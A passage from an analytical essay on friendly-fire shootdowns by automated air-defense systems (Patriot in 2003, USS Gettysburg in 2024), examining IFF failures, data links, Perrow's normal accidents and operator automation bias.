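In semi-automatic mode, someone must still decide to fire after a launcher is readied, but in automatic mode readying the launcher is the last human decision before launch. The standby order therefore meant that an instruction to ready the launchers was also consent to fire, but only for batteries in automatic mode.

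Keeping launchers on standby provided limited protection. Commanders could take as long as they chose before readying a launcher, but they had almost no time afterward. The protection also relied on everyone knowing which mode each battery was in.

### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White took off from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk on a bombing mission over central Iraq. He knew about the Tornado, and UPI (2003) reports that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of the main concerns in his last e-mail home.

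Just after midnight on April 2, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, returning to the ship. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's coordination center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected it too. Its crew concluded that the missile was coming at them and the unit they were defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives this as the official sequence.

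Soldiers at all three posts became more confident that the track was real because the others agreed and because of what they saw on their screens. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol was unlike any false track the crews had seen before, and it came with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the coordination center then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot what it meant. The first available launcher came to ready, and the system fired. Riggs reports that the two missiles were leaving before anyone could check the track amplification data.

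The crews' screens showed that they had destroyed the target, and they celebrated. The missiles had hit White's jet, and he was dead.

### Three versions of the order

Published accounts differ on who decided to fire. The Washington Post reports that, according to the official summary, the coordination center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study cited by Brookings, the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." In Hawley's account, nobody meant to approve a launch.

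Hawley's account of the mechanism is probably the most reliable, because he led the Army's study of how the crews had performed and his team had access to the inquiry boards' documents. Riggs, who wrote 13 years earlier and relied on unnamed sources, also says that an officer ordered the launchers up, which set off an automated launch. The official summary may have described the order by its effect. Riggs is less reliable on the Tornado, because his article says in one place that it appeared to be a cruise missile and in another that it appeared to be a ballistic missile.

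It is also unclear whether the missile track was White's aircraft. The official summary treats the track as a jet that soldiers mistook for a missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. By his account, the PAC-3 flew to a point where there was no object, switched on its seeker to look for a missile, and detected the F/A-18 instead.

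Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, offered a similar explanation to MIT Technology Review. He suggested that batteries close to one another had picked up each other's radar signals, generated false targets and matched them with real aircraft nearby. He also noted that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets, which is hard to explain if they had been aimed at the jets from the start. Postol presented this as a hypothesis, and Raytheon declined to discuss it.

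If the radars were interfering with one another, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence that a missile was real, because the same interference could easily make two batteries report the same false missile. Each crew would then take the other's report as confirmation. If the batteries' mistakes were instead independent, and each battery made one in 10,000 tracks, both would make the same mistake together once in 100 million.

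Nobody can now fully reconstruct the events. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had no recordings like those Fogarty used to correct the Vincennes crew's memories.

### The battery that waited

A few moments after White's death, another Patriot battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18. The battery had been tracking it as an unknown aircraft when the jet's symbol suddenly changed to that of a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. They were farther to the rear and had more time.

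The next day, the screens of the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the coordination center, so its officers could fire on their own authority, but they did not because they no longer trusted the system.

Unnamed soldiers reported both cases, and no official account confirms them. The cases still suggest that a crew with some time and a reason for doubt could spot the error with the equipment it already had.

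The Army's inquiry board judged the tactical director more harshly than Hawley did. It recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missiles after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight. The U.S. command eventually took no disciplinary action, though NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, which the article does not identify.

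After the second fratricide, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request approval. Iraq launched no more of them, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defense against them.

### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and identified three shortfalls, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

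The board's first criticism was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly." The system had already done badly in many training exercises, and the board remained puzzled that nobody had given the problem enough support to fix it. The board recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

IFF failure explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. If Hawley is right that the second track was false, no aircraft was at that position to reply, and even a perfect transponder on White's jet might not have removed the false missile from the screen. A working IFF could still have shown the crews that a friendly aircraft was close to their supposed target.

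The second shortfall was a lack of shared awareness. The board found that people tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but the systems lacked the links and the means to do so. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone," with its own battalion as its closest connection. The battery that shot down the Tornado did not have even a normal link to its battalion.

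Finally, the board criticized how Patriot was set up and operated. Its protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board accepted that such a design would be needed under heavy missile attack, but considered it poorly suited to the war that took place. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

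The board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, since Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and none had caused damage or deaths. Other sensors had observed eight of the intercepts well enough to count them as successes, and the ninth was a probable success. This is better evidence than existed just after the war, when critics told the Los Angeles Times that the claimed record rested on little more than one photograph. The crews therefore had some reason to trust the system.

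### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a system that was good at recognizing missiles could raise many false alarms. In 30 days of war, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, though dividing its figures gives about 4,600.

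Suppose that the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. This rate is only an illustration, since the board did not publish a measured one. Suppose also that the software recognizes every real missile. In 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false labels:

41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4

Together with the nine real missiles, that makes 13 missile labels, of which four are wrong:

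4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

The software would correctly identify 99.99% of friendly flights, yet almost a third of its missile warnings would be false. An operator who had heard only the first figure would trust the warnings far too much. The operator needs to know how likely a track labeled as a missile is to be one, which depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy has launched.

The result also changes quickly with the assumed error rate:

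| Friendly sorties mislabeled | False labels in 41,000 sorties | Share of missile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

The same software would have seemed much more reliable in a much heavier attack. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and the software had mislabeled one sortie in 10,000, four of its 904 missile labels would have been false, or less than half of one percent. An operator who stopped to question each label would mostly have delayed shots at real missiles. Patriot's designers had prepared for roughly that kind of war, and automatic mode made much more sense in it.

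A sortie is also a rather crude unit, because several batteries may observe one aircraft repeatedly. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. If each had observed every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false labels. The board likewise warned that, in an operation of this scale, even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide.

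Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports two fratricides in 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the Army's air defense commander considered unacceptable. This is lower than the 31% in the example, and the two fratricides amount to one mistaken engagement in about 20,500 sorties. The 18% rate is imprecise because there were only 11 engagements, and one fewer fratricide would have lowered it to 10%.

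The two percentages also measure different things, because the example counts labels and the 18% counts shots. Crews did not shoot at everything labeled a missile. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If "hundreds" meant 200, about 96% of missile labels were false, and the crews screened out nearly all of the false ones. Some of those tracks did not correspond to any aircraft, so their number does not give an error rate per sortie. But the 18% almost certainly understates how often the software was wrong.

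The fratricide rate also varied by type of target. One of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles was a fratricide, as was the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile. One case is too few for a meaningful rate, but it supports the British board's view that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too loose for the threat in Iraq.

### A system accident or a familiar mistake?

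Scharre and Hawley both call the 2003 fratricides normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The Defense Science Board did not use the term, but wrote that the incidents generally involved "a complex chain of events and failures." Each shootdown involved more than one failure. Patriot is tightly coupled, and its shared radar and reliance on indirect information also make it complex.

Perrow's definition also requires that nobody anticipated the interaction, and the shootdowns meet this condition less clearly. The board found that exercises had exposed the IFF weakness. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying tracks and that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem. Before the invasion, Riggs's team was in a battalion's operations center in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said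 afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war. According to an internal Army report that briefly appeared on a public website by mistake, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them, and doing so could have minimized the problem.

The Tornado shootdown looks more like a foreseeable error than a system accident. Several things went wrong, but in a sequence an engineer could have predicted: a jet with a dead transponder flies toward a battery, the software defines missiles broadly, and the crew has learned to trust the software. Transponders sometimes fail, and over enough sorties one was likely to fail on such a route. The missing communications equipment made the error harder to catch but did not change how it unfolded.

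The remedies also suggest a component failure, which can be repaired. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff. Either would probably have alerted the Tornado's crew, who could then have followed the existing procedure.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a stronger candidate for a normal accident. False tracks were a familiar problem, but this one led to White's aircraft through an unfamiliar sequence of events. That sequence probably required interference between radars, apparent confirmation from a second battery, a standby order that changed the meaning of a routine instruction, and an interceptor that found a different target from the one on the screen. Pike, the director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to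 operate so many Patriot batteries so close together.

Of the events in this case, the standby order best fits Perrow's theory. Commanders added a safeguard in response to one accident, and it interacted with the automatic mode in a way the tactical director did not expect. A better briefing might have prevented this, since it had to explain only four combinations of mode and launcher status. But the safeguard was about a week old, the director believed a missile was seconds from impact, and the wording of his order did not distinguish getting ready to fire from firing.

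## Does linking ships, radars and launchers add complexity or remove it?

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had no normal data link to its battalion, so its crew knew little about the friendly aircraft nearby. Connecting such a battery to other radars might help, but it can also reinforce an error. Ten days later, two other Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile, and the matching reports made the soldiers more confident that it was real.

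By December 2024, the U.S. Navy had far better links than those batteries, but that month the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two jets from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the USS Harry S. Truman. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, notes that all the units involved had a modern data link and Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that succeeded Mode 4.

### Three kinds of link

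Link 16 is an encrypted radio network on which ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks. Each unit forms tracks from its own radar and sends out the finished tracks. Normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it, and the others check whether the report matches one of their own tracks. Each aircraft on the network also broadcasts its position and identity, which is better evidence of what it is than a radar track because the information comes from the aircraft itself.

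Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares data at an earlier stage, with ships and radar planes exchanging their radar measurements before turning them into tracks. A processor on each ship then combines all the measurements into one track for each object. Because the processors use the same data and the same method, they should all produce the same picture. A ship can fire at a target that only another ship's radar can detect.

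The U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) applies a similar idea on land and extends it to the launchers. IBCS connects all the equipment to a common network instead of tying Patriot launchers to their own battery's radar. A control station can therefore use data from any suitable radar to guide an interceptor from any suitable launcher.

| System | What the units share | Status in 2026 |
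|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Finished tracks and each unit's own position | Routine service with U.S. and allied forces |
| CEC | Radar measurements | Routine service on U.S. carriers, cruisers, destroyers and radar planes |
| IBCS | Radar data and control of launchers | In full production since 2023; the U.S. Army is still converting its units, and Poland also uses it |

### What a link can remove

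A crew without a link can check a doubtful track again, but only with the same radar from the same place. If the radar or its software caused an error in the track, a second look may repeat it. A link gives the crew data from another radar, which tracks the object from a different angle and may not have the same fault.

An air defense scare in Washington, D.C., shows how such a check can work. According to The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense*, one radar in the city's network created a "mirror track," a false duplicate of a harmless airplane's transponder signal. No radar echo came from the duplicate's position. The system immediately flagged the duplicate and began pointing cameras at the spot. Human error still turned the anomaly into a scare, but the network had other sensors that could show the track was false.

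Links also loosen the coupling by giving a crew more time. If a linked ship is 20 km closer to the attacker, the crew learns of a sea-skimming missile when it is 47.6 km away instead of 27.6 km. For a missile flying at 300 m/s, that adds 67 seconds of warning and nearly doubles the 77-second decision window.

Combining measurements also improves accuracy. If one radar's typical position error is 300 m and another's is 400 m, and the errors are independent, the best weighted average has a typical error of 240 m:

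combined error = 1 ÷ √(1/300² + 1/400²) = 240 m

IBCS also keeps Patriot's single radar from being a common-mode connection, because launchers on a shared network can keep working with another radar.

People cannot coordinate ships' air defenses quickly enough by voice. Lee, Lundy and Krill (2002) recall in their history of ship air defense at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that analysts there found the Navy's data links needed major automation to coordinate the new defenses of the early 1980s, including Aegis.

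### What a link can add

A computer that receives two position reports has to decide whether they describe one aircraft or two. This decision is called track correlation, and an isolated radar never has to make it about another unit's reports. A simple rule is to merge two reports if:

distance between reports < 3 × √(first error² + second error²)

The square root gives the typical distance between two reports of the same aircraft. Multiplying it by three allows for unusually large errors. With the two radars above, the typical distance is 500 m, so the computer merges reports less than 1,500 m apart. Real systems also compare height, speed and course, but the same trade-off applies.

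If one ship has misaligned its radar by one degree, it will report an aircraft 100 km away about 1,750 m from its true position. That error exceeds the limit, so the aircraft may appear as two tracks, and a crew that has identified the first may treat the second as an unknown aircraft. Raising the limit to 3,000 m would probably fix this, but two aircraft flying 2 km apart could then appear as one track. If one is friendly and the other hostile, the track's identity will be wrong for one of them.

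Old data causes the same errors. A jet at 300 knots covers about 1,540 m in ten seconds, so a position reported ten seconds late is also just outside the 1,500 m limit unless the computer corrects for the delay. IFF also depends on correlation, because each reply comes with its own range and bearing and the computer has to attach it to the right track. If it fails, a friendly aircraft can answer correctly and still appear unidentified.

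A link can also make one report look like two. If one ship sends a track to another and gets it back under a different number, the returned track may look like independent confirmation. Sharing measurements instead of tracks reduces this danger, because a computer can count each measurement once. But CEC relies on every ship running matching software, so a fault in that software could give all of them the same wrong picture, and their agreement would not be evidence that the picture was right.

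The Navy can look for such faults by connecting real combat systems at several land-based sites and feeding them the same simulated attack. These tests may find software that fails to attach an IFF reply, but because operators do very little in them, they will not show whether a tired crew at sea would notice the missing reply.

### A cruiser that had been away

The Gettysburg was responsible for defending the Truman's strike group against aircraft and missiles. An officer on the Truman controlled the group's fighters, so Shukla sees a gap between the people directing the friendly aircraft and the people who might shoot at them.

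The two ships had little practice in closing that gap. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refueling ships cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. It entered the Red Sea on December 18, three days before the group's first attack on Houthi positions in Yemen.

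The cruiser's crew also did not know the plan for that attack well. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the Gettysburg's air defense team attending the rehearsal. According to Shukla, the crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other.

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that let the Gettysburg work with other units, including problems with identification and mutual tracking. In the week before the shootdown, the ship's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF failures a day.

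### The night of the shootdown

The strike took place on the evening of December 21 Greenwich time, as December 22 was beginning in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. According to Air Force Times, this surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern.

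| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:11 | An E-2D radar plane takes off and starts the CEC network |
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24–23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at the first jet |
| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires at the second jet |
| About 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

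By 23:23, most of the aircraft had landed. The Gettysburg's watch team believed all of them had, but several fighters, refueling jets and the E-2D were still in the air. The two approaching tracks were F/A-18F jets on their way to land. One had been refueling other aircraft that night, including the jet behind it.

Several sources of information had failed or weakened at about the same time. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar, apparently to protect a helicopter that was preparing to land on the ship. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the shots. The E-2D's radar, which might have filled the gap, was also having problems.

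The IFF fault was worse because it was intermittent. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, described old replies that stayed on the screen, missing Mode 5 replies and, in the investigators' words, "IFF not correlating with CEC." The ship could therefore receive a friendly reply without attaching it to the track CEC had formed. During the last five hours, the IFF equipment failed and the crew reset it five times, but nobody reported this to the strike group's commanders.

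The watch team in the combat information center changed shortly before the shootdown. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain approved firing in self-defense.

The first jet's crew watched the missile rise and assumed its target was a drone. When the missile turned toward them, both aviators ejected, and rescuers later recovered them. The second crew accelerated and maneuvered, and the missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

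### Who knew the jets were friendly

The carrier had the information the cruiser lacked. Shukla writes that the first jet had already checked in with the Truman's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. That is about half the usual speed of a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, so the track's speed should also have raised doubts.

At 23:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the strike group's admiral, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

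Most of that delay came after an order could have helped. The second launch followed the first by about 40 seconds, so only a very fast order could have prevented it. An order soon after the second launch might still have saved the second jet if the missile needed guidance from the ship in its final seconds, as most versions of the Standard missile do. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing on the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

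The War Zone reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. This is consistent with the finding that the battle watch captain gave no order, because others could have made the calls. Either way, the correct identification had reached the carrier's screens and radios but not the person deciding whether the Gettysburg would fire.

### An unofficial account of the software

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains the computer faults in more detail. Its author, Kevin Eyer, is a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He wrote it in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources.

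Eyer claims the software sometimes held up three kinds of message: IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from electronic warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar signals. He says one of these operators correctly identified the jet but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. He also says the missile system would have blocked a launch against a target with a confirmed Mode 5 reply.

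If Eyer is right, the same computer fault could have removed the friendly label from the screen, blocked the position report that might have restored it and disabled the safeguard against firing. The official findings partly support him, since investigators listed problems with IFF and Link 16 position reports. But Eyer wrote that CEC was down that night, while in Shukla's timeline the E-2D had started the CEC network hours earlier. CEC may have failed on the Gettysburg later, but Eyer's sources may also have been wrong, which is a reason for caution about his account of the software.

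### Perrow's markers of complexity

The clearest of Perrow's markers in this case is the common-mode connection. The display, the identification and the decision to fire all relied on the same track in the ship's computer, so a missing IFF reply affected all three. Reducing the main radar's coverage for the helicopter was a similar connection, but a planned one that the crew would have known about.

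The operators' information was also highly indirect, because it was night and they saw the jets only as symbols. A track with no friendly label looked the same whether the aircraft had not answered or the computer had lost its answer. The screen gave no obvious sign of when to stop relying on the ship's technology, yet Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on its accuracy.

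The evidence for limited understanding is just as strong. The operators on duty thought IFF and Link 16 were working. Those who had reset the equipment earlier knew more but apparently did not tell them. The fault also came and went, so a sailor who had seen IFF work a few minutes earlier had some reason to trust it.

The evidence for a feedback loop is weak. The Vincennes reported the false F-14 label to a superior, who then approved firing. But none of the accounts of the Gettysburg describes another unit repeating the cruiser's mistake back to it as confirmation. Other units had better information, but it did not get through.

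### Perrow's markers of tight coupling

The first marker is that the process cannot wait. The Gettysburg's crew believed they could not wait because they mistook the jets for cruise missiles, which leave little more than a minute to decide once they come over the horizon. The jets were no threat, so waiting would have done no harm. Misidentification also created a false deadline in the Vincennes and Tornado cases.

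The steps came in a fixed order, from unknown track to presumed missile to launch. But there was more than one way to deal with an unknown track, which counts against tight coupling. The E-2D had sent fighters to intercept suspected missiles earlier that night, and the cruiser could have asked the carrier whether it had aircraft on approach.

The team aboard the cruiser Gettysburg had a minute or two to question the tracks. Others in the strike group, which had several ships, a radar plane and two command teams, had hours to report the IFF failures or warn the Gettysburg that jets were still returning. This is probably what investigators meant when they found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown.

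The remaining marker is reliance on buffers that designers put in beforehand, which here included IFF, the captain's consent and the admiral's power to override him. Shukla calls this last arrangement "command by negation", in which a subordinate may act unless a superior stops him. It works well if the superior can see a mistake in time, but here the admiral on the carrier had less than a minute to intervene. The only improvised buffer was the voice call to stop shooting, which came too late for the first jet.

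The network was therefore complex by most of Perrow's markers. Its coupling was fairly loose during the evening, when people could have reset equipment, briefed the new watch team or changed the firing rules, but it became tight after the crew decided that the tracks were missiles.

### A fault on many ships

At the Navy's briefing on the investigation, an unnamed officer said that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board." The War Zone also quotes an officer who said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to fix deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system.

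This makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one captain's error. Another captain on the same ship would have had the same faulty IFF display, and the crew of another ship that came to help might have had it too. The fault was an unusual common-mode connection because it linked ships through identical software even when they were not exchanging data.

The Navy's investigation cited the faulty equipment as one reason for concluding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent." The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention equipment. It names a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup," the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes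 malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the E-2D's radar.

Yet the software fault cannot fully explain the shootdown. More than 30 U.S. surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. Many of them may have had the same fault, but most of their crews did not shoot down a friendly jet. The Gettysburg differed in how little it had worked with the carrier, in the change of watch and in the belief that every aircraft had landed.

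The investigators had good grounds to call this shootdown preventable. A report of the five IFF failures, a handover that mentioned them or a call to the Truman would probably have prevented it. But they were judging one accident, with a full timeline and no time pressure, and their judgment does not mean that the next crew will recognize a different combination of faults. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, came closer to Perrow's view when he admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

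The Washington Times reports that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly, but because of the redactions, the released accounts do not show which of these Hodges himself saw before he decided. This matters because it would be easier to blame him if he ignored contrary evidence than if nobody showed it to him.

### When a link is a buffer

A link works as a buffer when it gives the crew evidence that could contradict what they already believe. The approach controllers' radio contact with the jet was such evidence because, unlike another copy of the cruiser's own track, it did not depend on the Gettysburg's IFF or radar.

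The difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a ship fails to recognize a friendly aircraft about 10% of the time. Nine percentage points come from local causes, such as weather or a bad antenna, and one from a software fault that affects every ship at once. If three linked ships check the same aircraft, and one correct answer is enough, the chance that all three fail is about:

1% + 9% × 9% × 9% ≈ 1.07%

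These rates are invented, but they show how a network can be safer than a single ship and still less safe than it looks. Linking three ships reduces the failure rate from 10% to about 1%. If all the failures were independent, the rate would be 0.1%, so a commander who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten. A fourth ship would barely help, since no number of ships could bring the rate below 1%.

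The calculation also assumes that one correct answer is enough to stop a shot. On the night of the shootdown, the correct answer was on the Truman, and the Gettysburg fired anyway. A link is a buffer only if the person about to fire learns of a disagreement between units in time to act on it. A system that merges conflicting reports into one track may hide that disagreement from the crew.

Failures of the link itself also have to be obvious to the crew. A crew that knows it is isolated can be more cautious about unknown tracks, but if it wrongly believes its IFF is working, it will treat a missing reply as evidence that the track is hostile. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems are all working, and that commanders should impose tighter procedures when they know that IFF or data links are unreliable. The Gettysburg's IFF was unreliable well before the Houthis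 fired, with 11 failures a day. The strike group's commanders did not know about these failures, so they could not weigh the risk that tighter procedures would slow the ship's defense against a real missile.

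## When does an operator loosen the coupling?

A rule that makes a weapon wait for a person's approval doesn't always stop a mistaken shot. The pause should add slack, and so act as a buffer in Perrow's terms, because it gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. But people approved the shots at Iran Air Flight 655, at the British Tornado and, from the Gettysburg, at friendly fighters.

Approval works as a buffer only if the operator has time to examine the target before the decision window closes. The operator also needs a source of information other than the machine's track, because a second look at a wrong track will show the same error. The operator must also have the skill to recognize a bad recommendation and the authority to refuse it.

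Extra time doesn't make up for a lack of reliable information, or vice versa. A crew with five minutes but only a faulty track to study will probably still reach the wrong answer, and a Phalanx operator with an excellent camera has no time to use it.

### From operator to supervisor

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea of supervisory control from a problem in spaceflight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so people on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment. Sheridan proposed that they share the work with the computers on board. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) apply the idea to air defense in *The Human Side of Automation*, a review of earlier research for the U.S. Army. An air defense crew sits close to its equipment, but the targets move too fast for people to control every step.

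Sheridan described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan say a Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to veto, which they consider too short to sort out false targets or check with anyone else whether an aircraft is friendly.

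They also attribute the friendly fire incidents of 2003 to problems with automatic mode. That explanation fits the loss of the F/A-18. But by Scharre's account, the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, so the crew had to approve the launch, and they did.

Supervising a weapon requires different abilities from operating one. The engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted the work of controlling a machine into three kinds. Skill-based work consists of practiced movements, such as typing a command. Rule-based work follows a known procedure. In knowledge-based work, no procedure fits, so the operator has to reason from an understanding of the situation. Automation takes over most of the movements and many of the procedures, which leaves the supervisor with the unusual cases.

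Those cases are also the hardest to judge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that someone who monitors an automatic system has to know how it should behave. She suspected that early automated systems relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and asked where later supervisors would learn those skills.

### Hawley's study of the Patriot crews

After the 2003 fratricides, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the air defense branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. He worried about what he called a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation." Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate.

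They ran no experiment, and Vane did not want another step-by-step reconstruction of the accidents. Their conclusions about causes are the judgments of experts with unusually good access. They also knew Vane's suspicions from the start, which may have influenced what they looked for.

Hawley used the term "undisciplined automation" for automating tasks without enough regard for the effect on the remaining operators. Patriot's developers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks were left for the operators, whether people could perform them or how to train for them. The Army had assumed that crews would make up for the software's known trouble in classifying tracks, but never tested this.

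This is his best-documented finding, because he and his colleagues later reviewed test reports and assessments going back to the 1980s. The evaluators had concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Their documents did not mention Three Mile Island or the Vincennes, although specialists had widely discussed both as failures of people working with complex equipment.

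Hawley found that the crews misused the automation by relying on it too much, which researchers call automation bias. The evidence includes the inquiry boards' papers and what his team heard and saw at Fort Bliss. Cummings and colleagues quote a 2003 Army document that described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the Patriot system.

That description is probably too strong, because crews held fire on most of the false missile tracks that Riggs reported. Nobody measured how often crews accepted a wrong label when they could have questioned it, so the extent of the bias is uncertain. Hawley was careful not to blame the crews too much, who had done what their training and their branch's culture had taught them.

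Hawley's strongest evidence, after the design history, concerns training. The Army's inquiry board criticized "rote drills," and Hawley's team saw the same pattern when a unit prepared for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the performance goals. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent.

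Drill prepares crews for what Rasmussen calls rule-based work. They become quick at the expected sequence and may feel ready for combat as a result. A friendly jet mislabeled as a missile calls for knowledge-based work, because following the correct procedure for a missile would be a mistake.

Experience might have filled the gap, but the branch tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to key positions in the control stations. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley cites research showing that operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army often reassigned them before then.

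Patriot began only one step beyond its predecessor, and the Army added automatic functions over 25 years as threats changed. No single upgrade turned the crew from operators into supervisors, so there was no obvious moment to redesign their job. Hawley concluded that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can together produce "a de facto fully automated system," even when a person officially makes the decision.

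### Vigilance, bias and overload

Laboratory research helps explain these problems, though much of it involves tasks unlike missile defense. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Some designers have tried to keep operators alert by having them fill in a log, but people can make the entries without thinking.

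A Patriot crew's watch is much longer. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues report in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019) that operators in a war zone typically work for 12 to 24 hours. Each crew also sees few errors. If 60 batteries shared 200 false tracks equally over a 30-day war, each battery would see about three, or one every nine days. If there were only four false tracks in the whole war, most crews would never see one.

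Poor vigilance is nonetheless a weak explanation for the two shootdowns of 2003. Both crews were watching a symbol that alarmed them, and they misjudged it. Lapses of attention matter more when the operator can only veto an engagement.

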